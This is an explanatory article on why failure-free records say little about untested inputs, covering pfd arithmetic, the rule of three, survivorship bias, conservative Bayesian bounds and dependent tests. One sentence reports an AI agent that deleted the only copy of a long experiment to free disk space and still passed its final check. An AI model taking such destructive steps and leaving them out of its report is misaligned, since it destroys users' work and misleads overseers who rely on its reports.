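# Why a Clean Safety Record Does Not Bound the Risk from Untested Inputs

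## What does a failure-free record tell you, and what does it leave out?

A failure-free record, or clean record, is a period of operation or testing in which nobody observed a failure. Engineers, regulators and buyers often rely on such records. Passengers trust an aircraft type with millions of uneventful flights more than a new one, and a company that wants to reuse an operating system in a safety-critical product will cite the hours it has already run without trouble. Researchers in software reliability engineering, the field that studies how often programs fail in use, have worked for decades on how much trust these records justify. A system that has never failed may be safe, or it may not yet have received the inputs on which it fails, and its record looks the same in either case.

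### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out the standard distinction between failures, errors and faults. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the established or supposed cause of an error.

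Suppose a programmer writes a phone's alarm app with the rule that it rings when the clock shows the time the user has set. In many countries, clocks jump from 02:00 to 03:00 on one night in spring. An alarm set for 02:30 ought to ring half an hour after the jump, at 03:30, but the clock never shows 02:30 that night, so the phone stays silent. The fault is the programmer's rule, the error is the alarm still pending after the jump for a time the clock has skipped, and the failure is the silence at 03:30.

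Avižienis and colleagues call a fault dormant as long as it causes no error, and this one is dormant on all but one night of the year. Even on that night, the error may not lead to a failure. If the owner happens to get up at 03:10 and switches the alarm off, nobody sees anything go wrong. Many errors never reach the outside of the system, so the number of observed failures is a poor guide to the number of faults inside.

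### Demands, profiles and failure regions

Each occasion on which a system must respond is a demand. For the app, a demand is one alarm coming due. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the demands that a system meets in a given use, and the failure region is the set of demands on which it fails: here, alarms set for any minute from 02:00 to 02:59 on the night of the change. The probability of failure on demand, or pfd, is the chance that the system fails on a demand drawn at random from the profile. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, writes it as a sum, which in slightly simplified notation is

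pfd = Σ P(x) · F(x),

where P(x) is the probability of demand x under the profile, and F(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it does not. The program fixes F. The user fixes P.

Two people can run the same app, with the same fault, and have different pfds. A baker who sets it for 02:30 every night of the year has one demand in 365 fall in the failure region, so the pfd is about 0.0027. An office worker who sets it for 07:00 every day has a pfd of zero from this fault. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, a paper on how much reliability anyone can demonstrate for critical software, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) noted that the reliability of operating systems also differs greatly from one site to another. Zhao extends the point to language models, where one person gets steady help from a highly ranked model while another runs into frequent errors.

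After ten years and some 3,650 punctual mornings, the office worker may well recommend the app to the baker. The record is genuine, but it includes no demands from the failure region.

### The planes that came back

Survivorship bias is the mistake of drawing conclusions from the cases that passed some selection when the cases that did not are missing from the data. The best-known warning about records of success is a popular story about this mistake from the Second World War. In the story, American officers wanted to armour their bombers where the returning planes had the most bullet holes, and the statistician Abraham Wald told them to armour the places with the fewest.

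The mathematician Bill Casselman points out in *The Legend of Abraham Wald* that Wald's eight memoranda contain no advice on armour, and that only one deals with the parts of a plane. W. Allen Wallis, who worked with Wald in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, later supported part of the story. He wrote that the military had been inclined to protect the parts with the most hits, and that Wald's methods started from the reason this was wrong.

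*A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980), a reprint of the wartime memoranda, includes the reasoning. In one hypothetical example, 400 planes fly a mission and 359 return: 240 without a hit, 68 with one, 29 with two, 12 with three and 10 with four. Suppose that enemy fire causes every loss and that a plane survives each hit with the same probability q. Then the 68 planes that returned with one hit are the survivors of 68/q planes that took exactly one, the 29 with two hits are the survivors of 29/q², and so on. These groups must add up to the 160 planes that were hit, so q is about 0.85.

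If bullets strike each part in proportion to its area, the engines should have about 27% of the hits, but on the returning planes they have 19%. The chance of surviving a hit on the engines is then 0.19/0.27 × 0.85, or about 0.61.

| Part | Share of surface area | Share of hits on returning planes | Estimated chance that one hit downs the plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 27% | 19% | 39% |
| Fuselage | 35% | 39% | 5% |
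| Fuel system | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Other parts | 23% | 27% | 2% |

Wald stated that the returning planes alone could not supply this answer. If every hole is in one area, either no bullets hit the other area or every bullet that hit it may have brought the plane down. To tell which, he needed separate evidence of how the hits were distributed, either from the known dispersion of the guns or from a trial with dummy bullets.

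The analogy with safety records holds here. If some kind of input is absent from a log of successful runs, it could be harmless or catastrophic, and no amount of studying those runs will settle which. Knowledge of the operational profile, meaning which inputs could have arrived and how often, serves the same purpose as the dummy bullets.

In other respects the analogy makes safety records look more informative than they are. Wald knew that 41 of the 400 planes were missing, and his method depended on those losses. If all 400 had come back, as in a failure-free record, his equation would have had only one solution, q = 1, meaning that hits do no harm. The evidence is also missing for a different reason. In Wald's example, the engines had taken plenty of hits, but the evidence was lost with the planes. In its first summer, the baker's app had no such evidence to lose, because the inputs that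 might make it fail had not yet arrived.

### How an unsafe system gets a clean record

The case where the dangerous input has not yet arrived is probably the easiest to overlook, because nobody has made a mistake. A baker who installs the app in April will have more than 300 good nights before the bad one. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, a 2022 paper on evidence from failure-free tests, describes two ways this can happen in testing. The environment may by chance produce a run of easy inputs, or the procedure that generates the test cases may have a flaw that makes it systematically miss the failure region. The flaw is worse, because running the same procedure for longer will add successes without ever reaching the failure region.

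Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, gives examples from industrial practice. Some critical software has a maintenance mode, triggered by a particular combination of input values, in which it no longer performs its critical function. The maintainers know the combination, but a client who wants to reuse the software may not, and the operating history the maintainers hand over will usually contain no instance of it. If the client's application occasionally produces that combination, the software will occasionally fail, even though the new operating profile otherwise matches the old one. In another case, developers had tried to rule out any dependence on satellite positioning signals and assured the assessors that their software had none. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. An ordinary log would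 not have recorded whether the signal was present, because it always had been.

A record can also be clean because nobody noticed a failure. The baker, for example, may already have been awake at 03:30. Ladkin therefore allows statistical use of a record only if every failure was detected, including failures masked by other failures. Failures can also go unnoticed in AI agents, which are programs that use language models to carry out long tasks on their own. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, examined runs that had passed their final check. In one run, the agent had run out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long experiment to make room. Checking only a system's final version can similarly miss unsafe earlier versions. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) studied programs that language models rewrite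 over successive generations. With one model as the editor, all 66 histories ended in a correct program, but 39 had passed through an unsafe version.

Finally, somebody may have kept only the systems with clean records, which is survivorship bias in the strict sense. A shop that drops every alarm app after its first complaint will stock only apps without complaints, and some of them will have been lucky. The selection can happen before an assessor sees anything. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) takes into account that developers may have already tuned a system to pass a test that permits no failures.

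It matters why the record is clean. More running time may expose an input that had not yet arrived, but it will not reveal a failure that no one can detect or bring back systems that someone has discarded.

### Why success on nearby inputs proves little

In much of engineering, success in one case is evidence about similar cases. A sound bridge that carries a forty-tonne lorry will carry one of thirty-nine tonnes, and engineers who want a margin can test it with a heavier load than it will meet in service. This works because the bridge responds smoothly to load, and because load is a known stress that the engineers can increase. Littlewood and Strigini argue that software normally lacks both. Digital systems map inputs to outputs discontinuously, so a small change in the input can change the output abruptly. Failures tend to result from unobvious coincidences of events, and there is often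 no single quantity that a tester could have increased to provoke them.

The alarm app shows how narrow the gap can be. It fails at 02:30 on the night the clocks go forward, even though it rings correctly at 01:59 and 03:00 that night and at 02:30 on every other night.

Testers often divide a large input space into subdomains, assign each a probability and spread the tests among them, as *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) does. This helps them allocate tests, but inputs within a subdomain can still behave differently. Someone who put all night-time alarms into one subdomain and tested a hundred at random would most likely see a hundred successes.

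Littlewood and Strigini mostly reject the proposal to build the same function in circuitry, because the trouble lies in the complexity of the design, and a circuit of similar complexity may be just as hard to validate. With language models, it is hard even to say which inputs are close to each other, because, as Zhao notes, rewording an input without changing the task can alter the model's behaviour.

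A failure-free record proves little about untested inputs, but it can provide some evidence. Many programs handle a wide range of inputs with the same few lines of code, and success on one of those inputs is evidence that the next will also succeed. But establishing that the inputs share those lines requires an analysis of the code, because the successes alone don't show it.

### What a clean record is good for

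A baker who trusts the alarm on a randomly chosen night of the year will be right 364 times in 365. That reliability is useful, and a long run of good nights is legitimate evidence for it. If demands are drawn independently from a fixed profile, the number of failure-free demands also gives an upper bound on the pfd at a stated confidence level. This bound covers only how often the failure region comes up under that profile, so three hundred good nights are evidence that bad nights are rare but no evidence that the alarm will ring on one.

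Zhao cites old IBM data on nine large software products, as do Littlewood and Strigini. About a third of the faults in those products would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running. In Zhao's illustrative calculation, removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2. So a program can be full of faults and still have a long clean record. People who use it as its earlier users did are right to rely on it, but someone whose work triggers one of those faults every day is not.

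Aviation depends on a careful version of this inference. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that the Airbus A320 series had by then made over 62 million flights, whereas the flight tests before certification might number about a thousand. A thousand flights cannot support a prediction about a whole fleet's lifetime. The paper argues that, together with the assurance work on the design, they need only support confidence in the first six months of service, when few aircraft will be flying. If those months pass without failure, they become part of the evidence for the next six, when the fleet is larger. Each prediction goes only modestly beyond the existing record, and each assumes that the coming months will put the same kinds of demand on the aircraft as the months before.

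## How low a failure rate can a clean record demonstrate?

A clean record is more useful for asking how high a system's failure rate could be and still have produced that record than for estimating the rate directly. The simplest estimate, the number of failures divided by the number of uses, is zero for any clean record, so it would make a system perfect after its first successful use. Breitung and Maes (2015), in *Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data*, describe a 2013 broadcast in which someone called the safety of certain Canadian gas pipeline joints "absolute" because nobody had ever reported a failure there.

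The arithmetic is easiest to follow if we assume that each demand is drawn independently and at random from the operational profile the system will face later. Real records often break this assumption, because tests depend on one another or the inputs change.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a program fails on one demand in 100. Its chance of getting through one demand is 0.99, and its chance of getting through 300 in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. So a program this bad has roughly one chance in 20 of a clean record over 300 demands, and a worse program has less. In general, a program with pfd p gets through n demands with probability

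(1 − p)ⁿ.

The zero-failure bound is the failure rate p at which the probability of no failures in n independent trials, (1 − p)ⁿ, falls to some small number, such as 0.05 for 95% confidence. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so the bound is about −ln(0.05)/n. Since ln(0.05) is −2.996, the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 99% confidence, ln(0.01) is −4.605 and the bound is about 4.6/n.

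| Target pfd | Clean demands for 95% confidence | Clean demands for 99% confidence | Time for the 95% test at one demand a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 5 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 50 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 8 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3.0 million | 4.6 million | 35 days |
| 1 in a billion | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion | 95 years |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more tests, but each tenfold reduction in the target pfd takes ten times as many.

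*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a case where the required failure rate was high enough to demonstrate by testing. A utility company had software for shutting down a nuclear reactor, with a required probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻³. The requirement was modest because the reactor had other defences, including a simple backup system without software. The company owned a simulator that could produce realistic emergencies, and the plan was to run 5,000 of them without a failure. As the table shows, 4,603 failure-free runs would have been enough for 99% confidence.

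If one demand in the test fails, supporting the same claim takes 6,636 demands in total. For a reactor, the regulator would also want the fault removed, and somebody would then have to decide how long the repaired program must run. Littlewood and Wright show that starting again with another 4,603 demands can be too lenient. An early failure suggests that the developers are less capable or the problem is harder than assumed, and a system that can restart the same test indefinitely will eventually pass by luck. Under their alternative rule, if the failure occurs on the 1,000th demand, the repaired program must complete another 5,635 without failing. If it occurs on the last demand of the original test, the repaired program must complete another 2,033.

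### What "95% confidence" means

The 95% describes the method. If someone repeated the testing many times and calculated a bound from the number of failures each time, at least 95% of those bounds would be above the true pfd.

Concluding that this particular system has a 95% chance of being below its bound requires a prior, meaning a probability for each possible pfd before the test. Ladkin describes confidence roughly as this kind of probability, a better than 19-in-20 chance that the claim is true. If the prior treats every pfd from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the confidence level and this probability nearly coincide, and Littlewood and Wright's 4,603 demands become 4,602. With other priors, the two can differ widely. Suppose every program from a workshop fails on one demand in 50. About one in 430 of them will get through 300 demands by luck and receive a bound of one in 100, but the chance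 that its pfd is below that bound is zero, because its pfd is one in 50.

The bound is also a poor estimate of the pfd. A perfect program and one that fails on average once in 1,000 demands get the same bound if both complete 3,000 without failure. Littlewood and Wright warn against treating 10⁻³ as the worst case once a program has passed a test for a pfd of 10⁻³ at 99% confidence. The remaining 1% covers every value from 10⁻³ to 1, and the test doesn't show where in that range the pfd might be.

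### A small rate at large scale

After one million clean uses, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is three in a million. That allows at most about one failure a year for a product used a thousand times a day, but up to 3,000 failures a day for one used a billion times a day, though the true number could be zero in either case.

Voas, Voas and Miller, in *A Model for Assessing the Liability of Seemingly Correct Software*, used the same arithmetic to set insurance premiums. Suppose a failure would cost the insurer $1 million, and the insurer charges that loss multiplied by the 95% bound for each run of the program. After ten clean tests, the price is about $259,000 a run. After a million, it is $3 a run, so a program that runs a thousand times a day would cost $3,000 a day to insure, before any profit for the insurer.

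They also point out that as clean tests accumulate, the bound on the failure rate falls, but so does the chance that more tests of the same kind will find any remaining fault.

### The chance of another clean run

Operators often care less about a bound than about whether the system will get through the next year. Littlewood and Strigini answer this for a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing. They assume that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate λ, so the chance of getting through another t hours is e^(−λt). To represent an observer with no prior knowledge, they give every value of λ the same weight at the start. The clean record then multiplies each weight by e^(−λt₀), the chance that a system with that rate would have produced the record. Averaging e^(−λt) over the new weights gives

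P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. After one clean year, a system has an even chance that the next year will be clean, and a 1 in 11 chance that the next ten all will be.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that total ignorance is unrealistic, since an assessor usually knows something about the developers and their methods. But the prior has to be very favourable to make much difference. In one of their examples, an assessor wants to conclude from 1,000 clean hours that the system has an even chance of running for a million more. To reach that conclusion, the assessor must have believed before the test that the chance of surviving a million hours was already 46%, so the test raised it by only about four percentage points.

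*Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) addresses the equivalent problem for separate demands. Its formulas combine random test results with the distribution of inputs and a prior for the pfd, and users can adjust the estimate if they revise the input distribution. Voas and colleagues summarise the result as an estimate of around 1/n after n clean tests. This is a third of the 95% bound because it averages over the possible values, whereas the bound is close to the worst of them. For the product with a billion uses a day, a million clean uses would give an estimate of about 1,000 failures a day, even if the product were perfect.

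### One failure in a billion hours

The best-known reliability target in this field is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour for critical systems on civil aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini, citing earlier work, show that this target is reasonable. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system that just meets it has about a 10% chance of causing at least one such failure. An aircraft has many critical systems, so a much weaker target for each would make accidents likely.

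By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer without prior knowledge needs 10⁹ failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years, for an even chance of another 10⁹. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below the target of 10⁻⁹ per hour takes three times as long. Even the fleet's whole working life would not be enough. A 0.1 chance of a failure over that life, at 10⁻⁹ per hour, implies about 10⁸ hours of flying. If all of those hours passed without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would still be 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, thirty times the target.

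The rarest faults in the IBM data, which E. N. Adams published in 1984, are in this range. Each causes one failure in 5,000 years, or 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. If one such fault could bring down an aircraft, its failure rate would be more than twenty times the target. A 10,000-hour test would have about one chance in 4,400 of revealing it.

Finding and fixing faults gets slower as testing continues, because the faults that cause the most frequent failures tend to appear first. Those that remain are harder to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini give test data from a command and control system whose estimated mean time to failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units of running time between the 40th failure and the 130th. That improvement of less than fourfold required a nearly twelvefold increase in total testing time.

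The aviation authorities dealt with the difficulty by excluding software faults from the 10⁻⁹ requirement. The certification guidance for aircraft software set no failure rate, on the grounds that no available method could establish one with enough confidence. Littlewood and Strigini object that if a risk analysis really calls for 10⁻⁹, the figure has to cover every cause of failure, including design faults.

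### Attempts to shorten the test

In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center examined several ways around the problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their example is a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which corresponds to a mean time to failure of 10¹⁰ hours.

Testing many copies at once shortens the wait, but not enough. The expected time to the first failure is about 1.14 million years with one copy, 114,000 years with ten, and 114 years with 10,000. Butler and Finelli add that such systems usually cost too much to test more than ten copies.

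Another proposal is to fix each fault as it appears, plot how the failure rate falls, and extend the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experiment on six programs. For one program, the trend would reach the target after testers removed 23 faults. Finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing, even if the trend held that far.

Redundancy is a more promising idea. Three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system takes a majority vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the versions fail independently, two of them will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. A system that votes once a second would then fail at a rate of about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Engineers could support that figure by testing each version separately, since each needs to be only moderately reliable.

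The weak point is the assumption that the versions fail independently. Without it, the chance of system failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻². In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs, and they failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini suggest one reason: some inputs are harder than others, so even programmers working separately tend to get the same ones wrong. A team could try to prove independence for its own versions by looking for joint failures, but if these occurred once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably show none. Redundancy can still make a system more reliable, but it doesn't give engineers an easy way to measure how reliable the system has become.

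### The IEC 61508 tables

The international safety standard IEC 61508 applies this arithmetic to the reuse of existing software. It grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding. Annex D of Part 7, which is guidance and not required for compliance, lists how much failure-free use would support each level. The table below gives the annex's values for 95% confidence, as reproduced in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022).

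| SIL | Permitted pfd | Clean demands | Permitted dangerous failures per hour | Clean hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 300 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 million |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 3,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 30 million |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 30,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 300 million |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 300,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 3 billion |

These are rule-of-three values for the stricter end of each band. The values for 99% confidence are about 50% larger, except that Daniels and Tudor's copy gives 460,000 clean hours for SIL 1. That must be a misprint, because it is less than the 3 million hours given for 95%.

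Ladkin describes a typical misuse in which a client wants to run a SIL 3 function on an existing operating system and has logs of about 10⁸ hours without a relevant failure. Whether this is enough depends on which end of the SIL 3 failure-rate band the client has to reach. Annex D requires 3 × 10⁸ hours, while Ladkin's tables use the lenient end, where the figure is 3 × 10⁷.

Ladkin's main objection is to counting hours. The rule of three works for hours only if the chance of failure in the next moment is the same at every moment. An operating system that has just started is very unlikely to fail in the next few microseconds, whereas one that is already crashing is certain to. He suggests that it would be more plausible to treat each run, from start-up to shutdown, as one demand. If each run lasted a month, a record of 10⁸ hours would contain only about 137,000 demands.

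Each of those demands would also be a month-long sequence of inputs that has probably never occurred twice, so the client could hardly show that future runs will come from the same profile. Ladkin concludes that the exercise is close to infeasible, although Annex D calls its approach particularly appropriate for operating systems. The approach suits protection functions much better, because their software can return to a fixed starting state after each use, which makes the demands much more alike.

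Daniels and Tudor think most software violates the assumption of a constant chance of failure. They imagine a program that adds one to a counter each time it runs and gives a wrong result when the counter passes 65,535 and returns to zero. After 65,535 clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about one in 22,000, but the next run is certain to fail.

This is a good objection to counting consecutive runs as if they were random draws, but a weaker one to the statistics, because the program also responds to the counter's value. If the testers had started each run with the counter at a random value, the pfd would have been one in 65,536, and a bound of one in 22,000 would have been correct. In practice, testers can do this only if they know about the counter.

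### Targets within reach

Measurements at more modest levels can still be useful. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that even a rough figure can change an engineer's decisions. In one example, a system fails if part C fails, or if the software and its mechanical backup both fail. The backup fails with probability 10⁻² and part C with probability 10⁻⁵. Engineers sometimes enter an absurdly low number for the software, such as 10⁻³¹, which makes part C look like the only thing worth improving. If they can justify only 10⁻² for the software, the software and its backup fail together with probability 10⁻⁴, ten times as often as part C, so the effort should go into the software and its backup.

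Demonstrating a pfd of one in a million at 99% confidence takes about 4.61 million clean tests, which is feasible for a small program. Ashmore's test system checked 320 cases a second on each processor core, so 32 cores would finish in under eight minutes. Some programs are small enough to test completely. One that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags has about 134 million possible inputs, and the same machine could try them all in less than four hours. If the program keeps no memory between runs, this would leave no untested inputs and no need for a bound.

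Fast testing helps much less with software that runs continuously. Demonstrating a rate of one failure in a million hours would take 4.61 million hours of testing, which Ashmore considers barely plausible. Butler and Finelli show that the testing time depends heavily on how often the system receives inputs in normal use. Suppose again that the target is a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure in ten hours, and that each test takes a tenth of a second. If the system normally receives one input an hour, the expected time to see a failure in testing is about 32 years. If it receives ten inputs a second, as in flight control, the expected time is over a million years.

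Looking back at the debate in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) deny having set a fixed limit, such as a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁴, on the failure rate that testing can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone can pay for, and faster computers had already lowered it. They add that once it is easy to run many tests, other doubts matter more, such as whether the software that checks the answers is correct. If an assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that the checker would miss a certain kind of failure, another billion tests with the same checker will not reduce that chance.

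Products in wide use can also provide evidence that no laboratory could. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990, and the evidence came from operating many copies. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe as human drivers. Americans had about 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles, so the rule of three gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years, but 10,000 cars would need only about six and a half weeks.

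Daniels and Tudor raise two objections that apply to evidence from fleets. A million copies running for an hour each add up to a million hours, but they cannot reveal a fault that appears only after two hours of continuous running. The count also covers only one version of the software, so any update restarts it unless someone can justify carrying over the old evidence. If the 10,000 cars received a new version every month, the fleet would drive about 180 million miles on each version, short of 275 million.

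## How much do prior evidence and dependence between tests change the bound?

The zero-failure bound depends only on the number of demands the program has handled without a failure, so it is the same for a program written in a weekend as for one checked line by line for years. Assessors would like to count that checking too, especially when they can't collect a long enough record. Real tests also often aren't independent, which gives assessors a reason to use a more cautious bound.

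Assessors relied heavily on design evidence when they licensed Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, recount that the station's protection software originally needed a pfd no worse than 10⁻⁴. Industry experts could not agree that the production process, tests and code analysis justified enough confidence in that figure. A review of the whole plant then found that 10⁻³ would be enough, partly because engineers could make a stronger claim for the simpler hardware backup. The regulators accepted 10⁻³ based on the production process and extensive code analysis. Testing on representative demands supported the figure only after the reactor had its licence. It was never clear how confident the regulators were in 10⁻³, or how confident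 they needed to be.

### The worst prior that fits

Bayesian inference can combine design evidence with a test record, but it needs a prior. An assessor who has studied the design may be able to defend the claim "I am 80% confident that the pfd is at most 10⁻⁵". Hardly anyone can defend a probability for every value between 0 and 1, so assessors often fill in the rest with a distribution chosen for convenience. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that when tests show few or no failures, a uniform prior adds unjustified assumptions and can make the result dangerously optimistic.

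Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced, lets assessors state only the beliefs they can justify instead of a full prior. They then consider every prior consistent with those beliefs and use the one that leads to the worst conclusion. If even that conclusion is acceptable, they don't need to specify the prior any further.

For the assessor who is 80% confident in 10⁻⁵, the worst prior before any testing is easy to find. It puts the 80% at exactly 10⁻⁵ and the other 20% at 1, meaning a system that fails every time. The expected pfd, which is the assessor's probability of failure on the next demand, is then

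0.8 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.2 × 1 ≈ 0.2.

This result has no practical use. By the same arithmetic, to get an expected probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻³ before testing, an assessor would need 99.91% confidence that the pfd was below 10⁻⁴.

A single success improves matters, because a system that always fails could not have produced it. After n clean demands, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each possible pfd by the chance that such a system would have produced the record. If the doubtful 20% sits at a pfd of z, the expected pfd becomes

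Suppose the failure rate per test is y = 10⁻⁵ with prior probability 0.8 and z with prior probability 0.2. After n independent tests without a failure, the probability that the next test from the same distribution fails is [0.8 · y(1 − y)ⁿ + 0.2 · z(1 − z)ⁿ] / [0.8 · (1 − y)ⁿ + 0.2 · (1 − z)ⁿ].

The table gives the result for several values of z after 1,000 clean demands.

| Pfd assumed for the doubtful 20% | Chance of 1,000 clean demands | Expected pfd afterwards |
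|---|---|---|
| 1 (always fails) | 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 9.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ |

A much worse system would almost certainly have failed during the test, and a much better one would add little risk. The worst-case pfd is in between, at about 1.1 in 1,000, close to 1/n. For very long records, it approaches 10⁻⁵ instead of continuing to shrink like 1/n, because the doubtful 20% covers only pfds above 10⁻⁵.

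With the doubt at its worst value, the expected pfd falls below 10⁻⁴ after about 940 clean demands. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, by Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, gives a round figure of 1,000 for the same example. With a uniform prior, the expected pfd after the same record would be about 10⁻³, so the design evidence lowers the estimate roughly tenfold.

### When the claim might be wrong

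A stronger claim about the design would have lowered the bound only slightly. If the assessor were 80% confident that the system was perfect, the worst-case expected pfd after 1,000 clean demands would fall from 9.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 8.4 × 10⁻⁵, because most of the risk comes from the 20% chance that the claim is false.

Bishop and colleagues apply this reasoning to a newly certified aircraft. Suppose the assessors are 99% sure that the chance of a catastrophic failure is at most 10⁻⁹ per flight, and certain that it is no worse than 10⁻³. Their upper bound for the next flight is

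0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵,

or ten thousand times the claimed figure. The Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima are their examples of how badly a careful assessment can occasionally go wrong.

The simple version of the method also has a floor. In the 80% example, the worst-case expected pfd can never fall below 10⁻⁵, however long the clean record, because the worst prior has all 80% at the edge of the claim. The 2011 paper removes the floor for assessors who think the program might contain no faults at all. A fault-free program passes every test, so a long clean record raises their confidence that the program is fault-free. In one example, an assessor is 99% confident that the pfd is at most 5 × 10⁻⁴. After 1,000 clean demands, the worst-case expected pfd is 5.04 × 10⁻⁴. It drops to 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ if the assessor began with a 50% belief that the program was fault-free, and to 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ with a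 90% belief.

Bishop and colleagues think experts could more easily defend a belief of this kind than a belief in a tiny but non-zero pfd. Someone might reasonably argue that a simple program with some formal proof of its correctness has a chance of being completely correct. It is harder to argue that a program is too complex to be correct but will fail only once in ten million demands.

### What a uniform prior hides

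Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, measured how much a convenient prior can matter. They began with the uniform prior, under which 4,602 clean demands give a 99% chance that the next 46 will also be clean. Then they kept only the probabilities it assigns to three ranges of the probability of failure on demand (pfd): up to 10⁻⁶, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴. Under the worst prior that matches those three probabilities, supporting the same claim takes 46,861 clean demands.

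The uniform prior puts 99.99% of belief above 10⁻⁴ but spreads it evenly up to 1, so nearly all of it falls on programs that a few hundred demands would expose. The worst prior concentrates the same 99.99% at about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, where a program has roughly a one in three chance of completing 4,602 demands without failure. The tenfold difference in testing comes entirely from the shape of the prior above 10⁻⁴, which an assessor would seldom have evidence for.

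Salako and Muhammad note that a prior that is conservative for one claim may not be conservative for another, so an assessor cannot reuse a worst-case pfd to predict whether the system will survive a year.

### When one test predicts the next

All these calculations assume that the demands are independent. Suppose a tester checks the baker's alarm app by picking one night of the year at random, setting the phone's clock to that night and running the 02:30 alarm a thousand times. Each test has a 1 in 365 chance of hitting the fault, but all thousand will give the same result, so the chance of a clean record is 364 in 365, or 99.7%. If the tester had picked a night at random for each test, that chance would have been about 6%.

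Failures can cluster for less artificial reasons. A driverless car may enter conditions in which it makes one mistake after another, or a first failure may corrupt a program's internal state and cause more. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, represent such clusters with a model that J. Klotz published in 1973. It has two parameters: x, the pfd, and λ, the chance that one failure is followed immediately by another. The probability of n clean demands is

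(1 − x) · (1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹.

The first factor is the chance that the first demand succeeds. The expression in the large brackets is the chance that a demand succeeds if the previous one did, and the fraction inside it keeps the overall failure rate at x for any λ. When λ equals x, a failure is no more likely after a failure than at any other time, and the formula reduces to (1 − x)ⁿ.

A program that fails on one demand in 100 has about a 0.00004 chance of completing 1,000 independent tests without failure. If λ is 0.9, the chance is 0.36. The program still fails on 1% of demands, but the failures come in bursts averaging ten, separated by clean stretches averaging 990 demands, so a clean run of 1,000 is not unusual. If λ is 1, the program either fails every time or never fails, like the alarm tested on a single night, and the chance of a clean record is 0.99.

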